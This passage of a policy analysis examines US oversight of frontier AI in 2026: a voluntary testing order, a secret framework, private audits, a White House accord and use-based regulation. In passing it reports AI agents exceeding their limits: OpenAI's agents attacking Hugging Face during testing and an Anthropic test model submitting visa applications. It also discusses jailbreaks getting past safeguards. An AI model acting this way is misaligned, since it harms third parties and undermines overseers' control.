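Trump was due to sign an earlier version on 21 May but cancelled a few hours beforehand. The text published in Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* is nearly the same as the final order and has the same clause against licensing. The main difference is that the earlier version allowed the government access for up to 90 days. In the example above, testers could have started on 3 July. According to the lobbying firm BGR, some industry officials wanted 14 days, which in the example would have meant starting on 17 September. The only other notable change BGR found is that the final order routes consultation with the National Institute of Standards and Technology through the commerce secretary.

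Trump told reporters he did not want to do anything that would get in the way of America's lead over China. Gizmodo, citing press reports, says David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had raised the industry's objections with him the night before. Sacks reportedly argued that companies were already cooperating, that a federal review could slow them down and help China, and that a voluntary review might become compulsory.

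Shortening the window addresses only the complaint about delay. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and a former counsel to the vice president, called the final order a "minor win" for the industry but said the fear of a voluntary system becoming mandatory remained.

That fear is realistic, because some supporters of voluntary testing want it to happen. In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body funded by the developers and backed by the US government. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, developers would at first share models voluntarily for up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before entering the American market. The heads of Microsoft and OpenAI supported the plan, and Elon Musk of xAI called it a good starting point. On this view, the voluntary stage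 is a trial in which a bad test does little damage because the results aren't binding. This is probably the strongest argument for starting with a voluntary scheme, though it doesn't support keeping testing voluntary.

### What is known of the August framework

The order left the details to a "voluntary framework", which the White House has not published. An official told reporters that the agencies had finished it by the 1 August deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials briefed companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Forlini's sources say that several smaller companies also attended, but *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) cites reporting that officials generally left smaller and open-source developers out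 of these talks. Both accounts could be true if officials invited only a few small companies.

Almost everything known about the contents comes from people who spoke anonymously to Axios after the briefing. Axios' *Scoop* is therefore much weaker evidence than the order itself, so the table lists the two separately.

| Question | Text of the order | Anonymous accounts of the framework |
|---|---|---|
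| Which models? | Those above a classified cyber threshold | Closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities and national security risks, with no clear definition of either |
| Open-weight models? | No separate rule | Excluded, with a statement that nothing restricts them after release |
| Who reviews? | The NSA director makes the key decision after consulting others | Officials from several parts of the administration |
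| Which version? | Not specified | One as close as possible to the public release |
| How do officials protect the model? | Confidentiality, security and intellectual property rules, to be written | High-security storage, limits on employees' access and detailed access logs |
| Who are the trusted partners? | Chosen jointly, with no criteria | Still unclear, including whether foreign governments can qualify |

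If the accounts are accurate, the framework defines covered models differently from the order. The order uses a measured score, while the framework's term, "national security risks", could mean almost anything. Excluding open-weight models is also odd given the order's purpose, since nobody can recall them after release. The exclusion might make sense if officials' priority was to avoid burdening developers who publish their work.

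When a government asks for a nearly finished model, its testers examine something close to what customers will use, so their findings are less likely to be out of date at launch. But the developer has little time left to fix any serious problem they find.

### Secrecy beyond the benchmark

The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework. When reporters asked why the framework was secret too, a White House official replied that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". That is true of many government documents and does not explain why this one is withheld. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan argues that secrecy favours the biggest companies because they have seen the rules and their smaller rivals have not.

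Semafor's *View* column offers a better defence. It says that nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe, and argues that the scheme's main use is to give the government a head start on what is coming. A government would want to keep a head start in offensive and defensive cyber operations private. This justifies hiding test results that describe working attacks, but it is harder to see how it justifies hiding how a company applies, how long officials may keep a model or what happens if they disagree with the developer.

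Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether voluntary testing works. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or even disclose who took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, chose to disclose in September that his company had submitted its Astra model for review and had found the process "productive", but a company that declined would not have had to say so. The administration did not answer CBS News' repeated requests for comment.

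### Where the scheme could miss a dangerous model

The Congressional Research Service warns that developers may refuse testing, that criteria may be too narrow and that reviews may be too short. A developer has already refused in Britain, where testing by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, is also voluntary. *AI Regulation Under Pressure*, a law firm's commentary published on Mondaq, reports that Anthropic did not submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to AISI before release and calls this a first for a major model. A single refusal doesn't show that the system is failing, but it does show that even a developer known for supporting tests may skip one, and the government has no direct remedy under a voluntary scheme.

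Accounts given to Axios suggest that the framework's criteria will exclude many companies with less advanced systems, along with everyone who publishes model weights. But Nguyen warns that too broad a definition would exhaust the few people who can do the testing. He also thinks officials should examine whole systems, including the tools and networks that a model connects to. Thirty days may be too short for that, especially if the developer keeps changing the system.

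The scheme also depends on what defenders do with their early access. Ferren notes that finding flaws is often easier than repairing them, and that many school districts and water plants have more basic security problems than anything an AI model would discover. Suppose a model finds 500 serious flaws in October and the partners repair 300 before the public release. The other 200 are still unrepaired when attackers get the model, although the partners know where they are. A longer window would help only if someone had the staff to repair more flaws in that time.

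### One agency, two jobs

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises a different objection, which would apply even if every developer took part. The NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and no qualified outsider can catch a mistake. If the benchmark missed an important kind of attack, a dangerous model could score below the threshold, and the agency that wrote the benchmark would report no problem.

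The order softens this a little, because the Treasury and CISA help develop the benchmark and the director must consult other officials. But they all work for the same administration, and the duty to consult these officials does not let them overrule the director. The NSA also has its own interest in these models. It gathers intelligence from foreign computer systems, so it may see a model that is good at breaking into them as an asset as well as a danger. Ropes & Gray points out that the decision could have gone to a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

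The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models while cleared agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on the developers for money. They would be less independent of the government, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would appoint them. They could still catch technical errors, the problem the Federation most wants to solve.

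It also calls for published criteria for choosing trusted partners. Early access is valuable because a bank that gets the model in October can repair its systems a month before a competitor that has to wait until November. Without published criteria, the competitor cannot tell whether officials had a good reason for passing it over. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* quotes Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, who fears that officials could use the selection against companies in conflict with the administration. Publishing the criteria would not reveal anything about the secret tests, so the usual argument for secrecy does not apply.

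### The missing biological test

The order's benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. The text never mentions biological or chemical weapons, although Biden's 2024 memorandum called for tests of both. A model that was poor at hacking but good at planning work with pathogens would fall below the threshold. The framework might cover such a model under the phrase "national security risks", but nobody outside the briefings can check. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had shut down several attempts by scientists to use Claude for research that might have led to biological weapons, CBS News reports.

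CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, called CAISI until 2026, is the main body filling this gap. Rozen and Godoy report that, under separate voluntary agreements with developers, it also looks for ways models could help adversaries make chemical or biological weapons. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) suggests that assessments under the order may build on the centre's earlier evaluations. But developers are as free to refuse under these agreements as they are under the order.

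The centre has also lost standing since the order. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, which relies on anonymous sources, reports that days after Trump signed the order, officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while other agencies carried it out. The centre continued testing internally. A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, replied that Trump's AI agenda was a "whole-of-government effort" to which many agencies contributed. Her reply fairly answers the charge that the NSA is taking over everything, but the order does not assign biological testing to any of those agencies.

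By November the centre had no permanent leader and was still not publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). Its officials had also been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The administration has begun to revive biosecurity work it had cut, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats*. Better defences could limit the harm from an attack, but they would not show which models could help someone plan one.

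## The case for company controls checked by outside auditors

People who doubt that a government can inspect models reliably could cite CAISSI's troubles. A third view is that the government should do much less. Developers would run the controls on their own models, private experts would check that the controls work, and officials would at most supervise the experts. Anthropic's draft bill and the FRONTIER Act both lean toward this approach, and in September 2026 the Trump administration adopted a voluntary version of it as American policy.

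### Why the inspectors might be private

Most people who can assess what a frontier model can do work for developers or for the small private groups that test models. A government has to recruit them at public salaries, while a private auditor can pay the market rate and charge the developer for it. An auditor with several clients also sees how each handles the same problem, which one company's staff rarely do. This argument is weaker for weapons and cyberattacks, where an auditor would need security clearances or help from an agency.

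Private auditors can also change their tests as soon as a model does something new. An agency that had written its tests into regulations would usually have to consult the public before amending them. But this is an argument against fixed rules rather than government inspection, because government testers with an unpublished benchmark can revise it just as quickly.

The last argument is that officials who can hold up a model can use that power against a company whose chatbot gives answers they dislike, or whose owner supports the other party. American law offers developers some protection, though nobody knows how much. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, a mathematician challenged export rules that required him to get a licence before publishing encryption software online. In 1999, a panel of federal appeal judges ruled that the rules were an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The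 court then withdrew the ruling so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before they reached a decision. A court might also protect model weights less than source code, because people can't read weights.

Private auditing reduces the danger only if officials cannot dictate the result. If the state licenses the auditors, an official can pressure an auditor instead of the developer, and that may be harder for outsiders to notice.

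### A market for regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, worked out the theory in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Their proposal goes further than auditing, because the private bodies would write detailed rules as well as check compliance. It works roughly like this:

1. The government decides what outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
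2. Private organisations apply for a licence to regulate, and have to show that their methods can achieve those outcomes.
3. The law makes every company in the industry buy regulation from one of the licensed organisations. A company can choose among them and switch.
4. The government checks the regulators' results and can take away their licences.

Regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways of reaching the same target, and officials would not need to understand the technology as well as the regulators do. Hadfield and Clark recognise that regulators might compete by being lenient instead, so they propose government oversight strict enough that a lenient regulator would lose its licence. Clark's company would be a customer in such a market, which is a reason to read the proposal carefully but not to dismiss it.

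The theory suits cars better than frontier models. Cars crash often enough for a government to learn within a year or two which regulator is doing badly, but the AI harms that worry governments most are rare and very large. If a careful regulator keeps the chance of a catastrophe at 1 per cent a year and a lenient one lets it rise to 3 per cent, their chances of getting through ten years without a catastrophe are about 90 per cent and 74 per cent. After ten quiet years, the government would have little idea which regulator was more careful. It would have to judge them on something more frequent, such as near misses or how often safeguards fail in tests, and to do that well it would need much of the expertise that the market was supposed to make unnecessary.

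### The White House accord

President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*).

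The text fills one page. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models is to:

1. run internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that stop them from breaking into other systems
2. give an internal team the job of checking that the controls work and that staff fix any problems
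3. have an independent external auditor or evaluator make its own assessment of the controls
4. appoint an independent committee of the board to oversee all this and receive the reports

The first commitment covers training as well as deployment, so unlike a pre-release review, it would apply to an internal evaluation such as the one behind the Hugging Face attack.

According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. If a developer wants its filter to block 90 per cent of requests for working exploits and the auditor finds that it blocks 91 per cent, the control is operating as intended. Yet an attacker who tried ten phrasings of a request would have about a 61 per cent chance of getting through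 at least once, if each attempt were independent. A good auditor would point this out, but the accord does not require it to.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord has no common or government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The companies are to meet regularly and agree on standards. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's analysis, warns that these meetings carry an antitrust risk, because plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination among developers to slow the pace of AI.

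### The deadlines of December and January

The accord had no dates. Administration officials met the six companies on 3 December 2026 and set some, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026).

| Deadline | What the companies are to do | How firm the wording is |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team and hire the external auditor | "Agreed" |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | "Agreed" |
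| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | "Committed" |
| 31 January 2027 | Hold a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance | "Will aim to" |

The companies are therefore supposed to hire auditors a month before they have to settle the standards for the auditors to check. This could work well if the auditors help write the standards, though they would then be partly checking their own work. It is also unclear what the controls have to cover. The controls are meant to monitor models around "critical areas", but 凤凰网's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese report relaying the American news site Semafor, says the government and the companies had not fully defined the term.

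Four weeks is a short time to find an auditor, agree on confidentiality and decide what the auditor may see. The companies had known since September that they would need one, so some may have been close to signing. A company in a hurry could also meet the deadline without adding any scrutiny by hiring a firm that already tests its models as its auditor.

### If a company breaks its promise

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force of its own. Its text says only that turning the four steps into law may make sense over time. Breaking it could still have legal consequences. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that regulators or private parties could accuse a company of unfair or deceptive practices if it publicly promised an audit and did not have one. If the company's shares trade publicly and the false promise mattered to investors,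 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could act too.

Such cases would be easiest to bring over the most obvious failures, such as not hiring an auditor. They would be hard to win against a company that hired a weak auditor, because the accord does not define "independent" or set minimum requirements for the audit.

The accord might have more influence through contracts and lawsuits. Arnold & Porter suggests that customers could write the four steps into contracts, and that courts could come to see them as what a reasonably careful developer does. A company that never signed might then lose a lawsuit partly because it had no external auditor. This would take years, and a court could adopt only the standard the industry had reached, so a superficial audit may count as reasonable care if most audits are superficial.

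### The Super Intelligence Force

The Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump announced on 4 October 2026, is responsible for the government's side of the arrangement. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, citing a reported charter, names three vice chairs: Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members, as is Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. David Sacks, who reportedly argued against the first draft of Executive Order 14409, and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside government.

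The task force adopted its charter at its first meeting, on 15 October. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that this started a 120-day period, which ends on 12 February 2027. By then the task force must give Trump a report on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. The accord's last deadline falls 12 days earlier, which leaves just enough time for the report to cover whether the companies did what they promised.

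It has also commissioned the president's council of science advisers to conduct a separate study of risks, covering cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". Clayton told CNBC that Sacks will lead the study, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Three committees deal with incident reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. A working group under Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, follows up on the accord.

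Michael's committee is to design a system for developers to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards). The charter reportedly raises the question of whether the law should require such warnings. The warnings are voluntary for now, but the task force's leaders wrote that week that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated". They were responding to an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

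The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to a White House account reported in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. Clayton said the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing. Ferguson, who helps oversee the accord, runs the FTC, so he could also bring a case against a company that broke it. But the task force cannot license an auditor, reject one or order a second audit, so it does not yet supervise auditors in the way Hadfield and Clark had in mind.

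*CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. He knows this kind of body well from chairing the SEC from 2017 to 2020. The SEC supervises FINRA, a private body that writes rules for American stockbrokers, examines them, and can fine or expel them. But FINRA's authority comes from a statute, and most brokers who deal with the public have to belong to it. Without such a law, a similar body for AI would depend on its members' goodwill. Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, made a similar complaint about the task force itself, saying it lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress.

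### Audits by law in Illinois and California

Illinois has gone furthest in making audits compulsory. Its law, SB 315, requires yearly independent audits from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The accord's auditors should start a year earlier, but the accord, unlike a state law, lets a company leave whenever it likes.

California has focused on the auditors. Crowell & Moring reports that in autumn 2026 the state enacted two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, that create a process for validating AI auditors. The two bills started from different ideas.

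SB 813 began in 2025 as something close to Hadfield and Clark's market. Under the original text, the state's attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify AI models. Certification was voluntary, but developers would have had a strong reason to seek it, because they could have used it as a defence if someone sued over an injury or property damage caused by a certified model. If an auditor had carelessly certified a model, however, people harmed by it might have found it harder to win compensation.

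AB 1405 is closer to how states regulate accountants. Its 2025 text required auditors to enrol with a state agency before carrying out the audits the bill covered, required the agency to publish information about them, and let members of the public report an auditor's misconduct. A register like this makes it harder for unqualified firms to sell easy audits, but it can do little to stop a qualified firm from being lenient to keep a client.

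The two states' approaches would work better together. Each does little alone, because a developer could meet the duty to hire an auditor by choosing anyone, and could ignore a register it was not required to hire from. Congress may decide the issue before the states do if it adopts the Senate negotiators' limits on state AI rules.

### Evaluators inside the company

A yearly audit can miss what happens between visits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay dated 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed that developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies, and committed Anthropic to doing so even if others did not. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match the commitment.

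Embedded evaluators could help most with internal use, the stage outsiders know least about. They might read the logs while a model is still in training, ask an engineer why somebody switched off a filter, or notice that agents in a test had reached the open internet. An auditor who checks the records at the end of the year depends on somebody having written these things down.

The promise's value depends on its terms. An evaluator who needs permission to see each log will learn little more than a visitor would. One who needs the company's consent to publish or warn the government can only advise the company, which its own safety staff already do. Evaluators who work for a year in the same office as the people they are checking may come to share their view of which risks matter. Either company can also end the arrangement, perhaps when the evaluators have found something embarrassing.

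### Who pays the auditor

Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor. An auditor who writes a harsh report may lose the contract, and other developers who hear about it may hire someone else. This can affect the results even without a bribe, because an auditor can choose easier tests, accept a short deadline or describe a serious problem in mild language.

The best evidence on how much this matters comes from factories in India. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required many heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who measured its pollution and sent a report to the state regulator. The regulator certified the auditors and could decertify those who misreported.

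Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment on this system, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They took 473 plants and randomly put 233 of them under new rules, leaving the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules changed several things at once:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could not choose.
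- The auditors received a flat fee, set in advance, from a central fund instead of from the plant.
- Independent technical staff went back to a random sample of plants and repeated about a fifth of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors whose figures matched the repeat measurements more closely earned more.

The researchers also had measurements repeated at plants under the old rules to check how honest the ordinary audits were. Auditors had reported that 7 per cent of these plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. The false readings tended to cluster just below the legal limit, which is hard to explain by bad equipment.

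Under the new rules, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules in the same period, and they reported more honestly at the plants where the new rules applied. This suggests that how auditors were paid and checked mattered more than their character. Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others. (A standard deviation measures how widely plants differ, so this is a modest fall on average.) Most of the fall came from the dirtiest plants, which were most at risk from an accurate report.

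Because the new rules were introduced together, the experiment cannot show how much of the effect came from random assignment, central payment or the repeat checks. A government that copied only one of them might see a much smaller effect.

### From factories to AI models

AI auditors face the same conflict of interest as Gujarat's auditors, and it may be worse for them because they have only a handful of possible clients and losing one could cost an auditor much of its income. The Gujarat experiment is also evidence against relying on licences alone, whether in Hadfield and Clark's market or on a Californian register. Gujarat's auditors needed the regulator's approval and could lose it, yet most violations went unreported until somebody repeated the measurements.

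Central payment would be fairly easy to copy. Developers could pay into a fund according to their size, and CAISSI or an industry body could hire the auditors from it. Developers would still bear the cost, but none could punish an auditor by withholding a fee.

Random assignment would be harder. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and plenty of engineers who could measure smoke. There are perhaps ten frontier developers and not many more teams that can examine their models well, and some of those teams have worked for the developers or employ people who did. If there were four qualified auditors and six developers, random assignment would still stop a company from choosing the most lenient auditor, but each auditor would soon be assigned to the same companies again. Every auditor in the pool would also need security good enough to protect every developer's secrets.

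How reliable repeat checks are depends on what is being checked. A second team can rerun a hacking test on a saved copy of the same model, with the same tools and number of attempts, and should get a similar score. It can also check whether the company kept the logs it said it kept. But two honest teams may disagree about whether a model would help someone make a pathogen, because they use different prompts and define help differently. A regulator could not tell from their disagreement whether one of them had been lenient. If it paid auditors for agreeing with the second team, as Gujarat did in the second year, they might learn to run the most conventional tests and avoid the unusual ones that reveal new dangers.

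Gujarat also had a legal limit for each pollutant and a regulator that could close a plant for exceeding it. Nobody has set a comparable limit for what a model may do. Under the accord, the auditor's report goes to a committee of the company's board, which is supposed to make sure staff fix the problem. The company does not have to show the report to the government.

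## The case for regulating uses instead of models

Some critics of both government review and private auditing think the law should regulate how people use AI models instead of the models themselves. For example, they would punish anyone who uses a model to break into a bank, and they would spend public money on bank security, but they would leave developers free to release what they build. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out this view most fully in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. Free-market writers such as Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson share much of this view, mainly because they distrust regulation.

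Critics of model inspection argue that nobody can certify a model as safe, because the harm it does depends on how someone uses it. They also argue that good defences work whichever model an attacker has, that reviews favour firms that can afford them, and that publishing a model may be protected speech in the United States.

### The same email, honest or not

Narayanan and Kapoor use an example to show that a model often lacks the information needed to detect that it is helping with a crime. An attacker collects personal details from social media, picks out employees of a large company, has a model write each of them a persuasive email, and uses the passwords they give away. The request for the email looks the same whether it comes from a fraudster or a marketing department, because the plan exists only in the attacker's own program, so a filter strict enough to block the fraudster would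 also block the marketing department. Inspectors have the same difficulty, since they can examine the model but not the people who will use it.

The two support some oversight of developers, including transparency requirements, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. They also think that training models to refuse requests deters casual offenders, but they object to making the model the main line of defence.

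Phishing is the easiest case for regulating uses instead of models, because almost everyone who wants a persuasive email has an honest reason. But few people need a working attack on payment software, and an inspector can test whether a model can write one without certifying anything as safe. Just Security's *What Trump AI EO Got Right* argues that hacking ability is testable enough to serve as a legal threshold, and that review before release should therefore be compulsory. However, security staff also need models that can find flaws, so a high score on a hacking test is a better reason to warn banks than to ban the model.

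Rules on use also depend on a person choosing how a model is used, and nobody chose Hugging Face as a target when OpenAI's agents attacked it. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor called catastrophic harm from models acting against instructions "speculative". They expected that a system that took its orders too literally would fail in minor tasks first, and that its owners would then shut it down and redesign it. The attack partly fits this prediction, because the failure appeared in testing. But it also harmed another company, and OpenAI's chance to redesign its system did not prevent that harm.

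### Stopping a biological attack

Suppose a model gives someone with a little training in biology a workable plan for making a pathogen. They still need materials, equipment and practical skill that is hard to learn from text, as Kapoor and Narayanan point out in their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Each of these requirements gives others a chance to stop them.

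Suppose an attacker orders DNA from a company that makes it on demand. The company compares the order with the genes of known pathogens, checks who the customer is, refuses to make the DNA and calls the FBI. The attack should end there, whether the plan came from a frontier model or a textbook. An attacker who instead tried to get the live pathogen from a laboratory would face the Federal Select Agent Program, through which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Agriculture Department control who may hold the most dangerous pathogens. If both barriers failed, the CDC and local health departments would have to spot the first cases and contain the outbreak.

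The weak point in regulating uses is the DNA order. A 2024 White House framework tied screening to federal research funding instead of requiring it of every seller, so an attacker paying with their own money could look for a careless seller. Supporters of regulating uses therefore have good reason to want a strict law on DNA sales. Kapoor and Narayanan also want officials to track dangerous materials and to have trusted experts try to get past these defences with a model's help.

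### Stopping an attack on the banks

In the cyber example, the attacker wants to shut down payment software that many banks share, and begins by sending phishing emails to one bank's staff. The bank's mail filter should catch them. If an employee gives away a password, the attacker should still fail at a second login check that requires a physical key. An attacker who gets past both needs an unpatched flaw in the payment software, but the software's maker should already have used a similar model to find and fix it.

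CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, warns companies about flaws that attackers are using, and the FBI looks for the attackers. CISA can order civilian federal agencies, but not banks, to install a patch. Bank supervisors such as the Federal Reserve can examine a bank's security and penalise it for serious weaknesses.

Kapoor and Narayanan's best evidence comes from fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks. Anyone can download a fuzzer, and fuzzers have long found flaws on a scale no person could match. They helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders had deeper access to the systems they were testing. *You Can't Export Control the Future*, from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a free-market research group, likewise argues that hardening the systems in use matters more than trying to keep adversaries from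 getting computing power. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) recommends that governments preserve a mix of open and proprietary models so that defensive tools spread widely.

Banks are well defended compared with water systems, schools and small hospitals. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* recommends giving water systems and electric utilities open-source tools and, where needed, money and expertise. Requiring these organizations to improve their security is difficult too. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency told states to include cybersecurity in their inspections of water systems, but withdrew the instruction after several states and two water industry groups sued.

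### Buying time for the defenders

The most important reply is that these defences take time to build. Suppose the banks need 90 days to repair the flaws that a new model can exploit. If attackers get the model on the same day as the banks, the banks are exposed for up to 90 days. If the banks get it 30 days before the attackers, they are exposed for up to 60 days. Kapoor and Narayanan largely accept this point. Before Trump signed Executive Order 14409, they wrote that voluntary evaluations of the kind then rumoured could, if "done well", give defenders more time to prepare.

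They doubt that governments can gain much more time than that, because they think public models are at most a few months behind the best ones. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* describes a case in which several agents working together reproduced an ability of a restricted frontier model. If attackers can do the same during the banks' 30 days, the head start is much less useful.

A month of early access also helps far less against a pathogen than against a software flaw. A software company can release a patch in weeks, but it takes years to pass a law on DNA sales or build better disease surveillance. For biological risks, early access would be useful mainly for finding holes in the model's own safeguards, and that would help little with an open-weight model.

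The critics' plan also depends on the government acting in time. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that resilience, their word for the ability to withstand and recover from harm, needs new laws, money and cooperation between agencies, and that the American government has a poor record on all three. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock doubt that officials will see the danger early enough. They note that epidemiologists played down COVID-19 in early 2020, and that the International Energy Agency kept predicting that solar power would level off while solar grew by about 25 per cent a year.

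If Congress will not pay for the hospitals' defences, restricting a handful of developers may look like the only practical option. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that a country relying on such restrictions would be badly exposed once somebody stole a model or found a cheap way to train one. The sensible course is to both automate cyber defence and build the government's own capacity, as Rosen and Covino propose in *After Mythos*. Lawfare published a similar recommendation in July 2026, warning that an unprepared government might later have to choose between a crackdown and accepting a dangerous model.

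### What existing law already reaches

Breaking into a bank's computers is a federal crime whatever tools the attacker uses, and so is making a biological agent for use as a weapon, even if nobody releases it. The German Marshall Fund's *A Tap on the Brakes?* (2026) notes that Executive Order 14409 told the attorney general to prioritize enforcing cybersecurity laws. But prosecutors can do little about an attacker in a country that won't extradite them. These crimes also require a person with a guilty state of mind, and there may be no such person when an AI agent breaks in on its own.

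People harmed by a defective product can sue its maker. In testimony to the House, Thierer counts this among many laws that already cover AI, along with recall powers, civil rights law and consumer protection. He cites a joint statement in which the heads of four enforcement agencies under Biden said their existing powers applied to automated systems. Product liability may still be hard to apply to AI models, because it is unsettled whether a model counts as a "product" and a developer can argue that the criminal who misused the model caused the harm. A White House policy framework recommends that states not hold developers liable when other people use their models unlawfully, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. If Congress made that the rule, a hospital harmed by a hacker who used a model might be able to sue only the hacker, even if it could not find the hacker or collect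 any money.

Consumer protection law gives the government more grounds to act. The FTC can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A practice is deceptive if it misleads reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by its benefits. The commission has used these powers against companies that failed to protect customers' data, so it could plausibly use them against a developer that failed to contain its agents.

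The FTC may be about to try this approach. On 30 September 2026 it confirmed an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies that it had opened in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Curi (2026) first reported, in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, that the commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas two weeks later. Each subpoena is more than 50 pages long and demands records on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The commission also reportedly plans to question senior executives under oath. In September its chairman, Ferguson, suggested that developers should be liable if agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests end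 up hacking someone.

The same week, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws (Engadget, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*). When the FTC confirmed its own investigation, it had not said whether it had found any violation (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*).

The subpoenas show that a government can compel developers to hand over internal records without a new AI law, while the voluntary scheme cannot compel them to. But the subpoenas came three months after the attack on Hugging Face, and the FTC has no classified knowledge of weapons to test a model against. It may also struggle to show that hacking another business injured consumers. Even if it succeeds, it generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice unless the company also broke a specific rule or an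 earlier order.

### Who can afford a review

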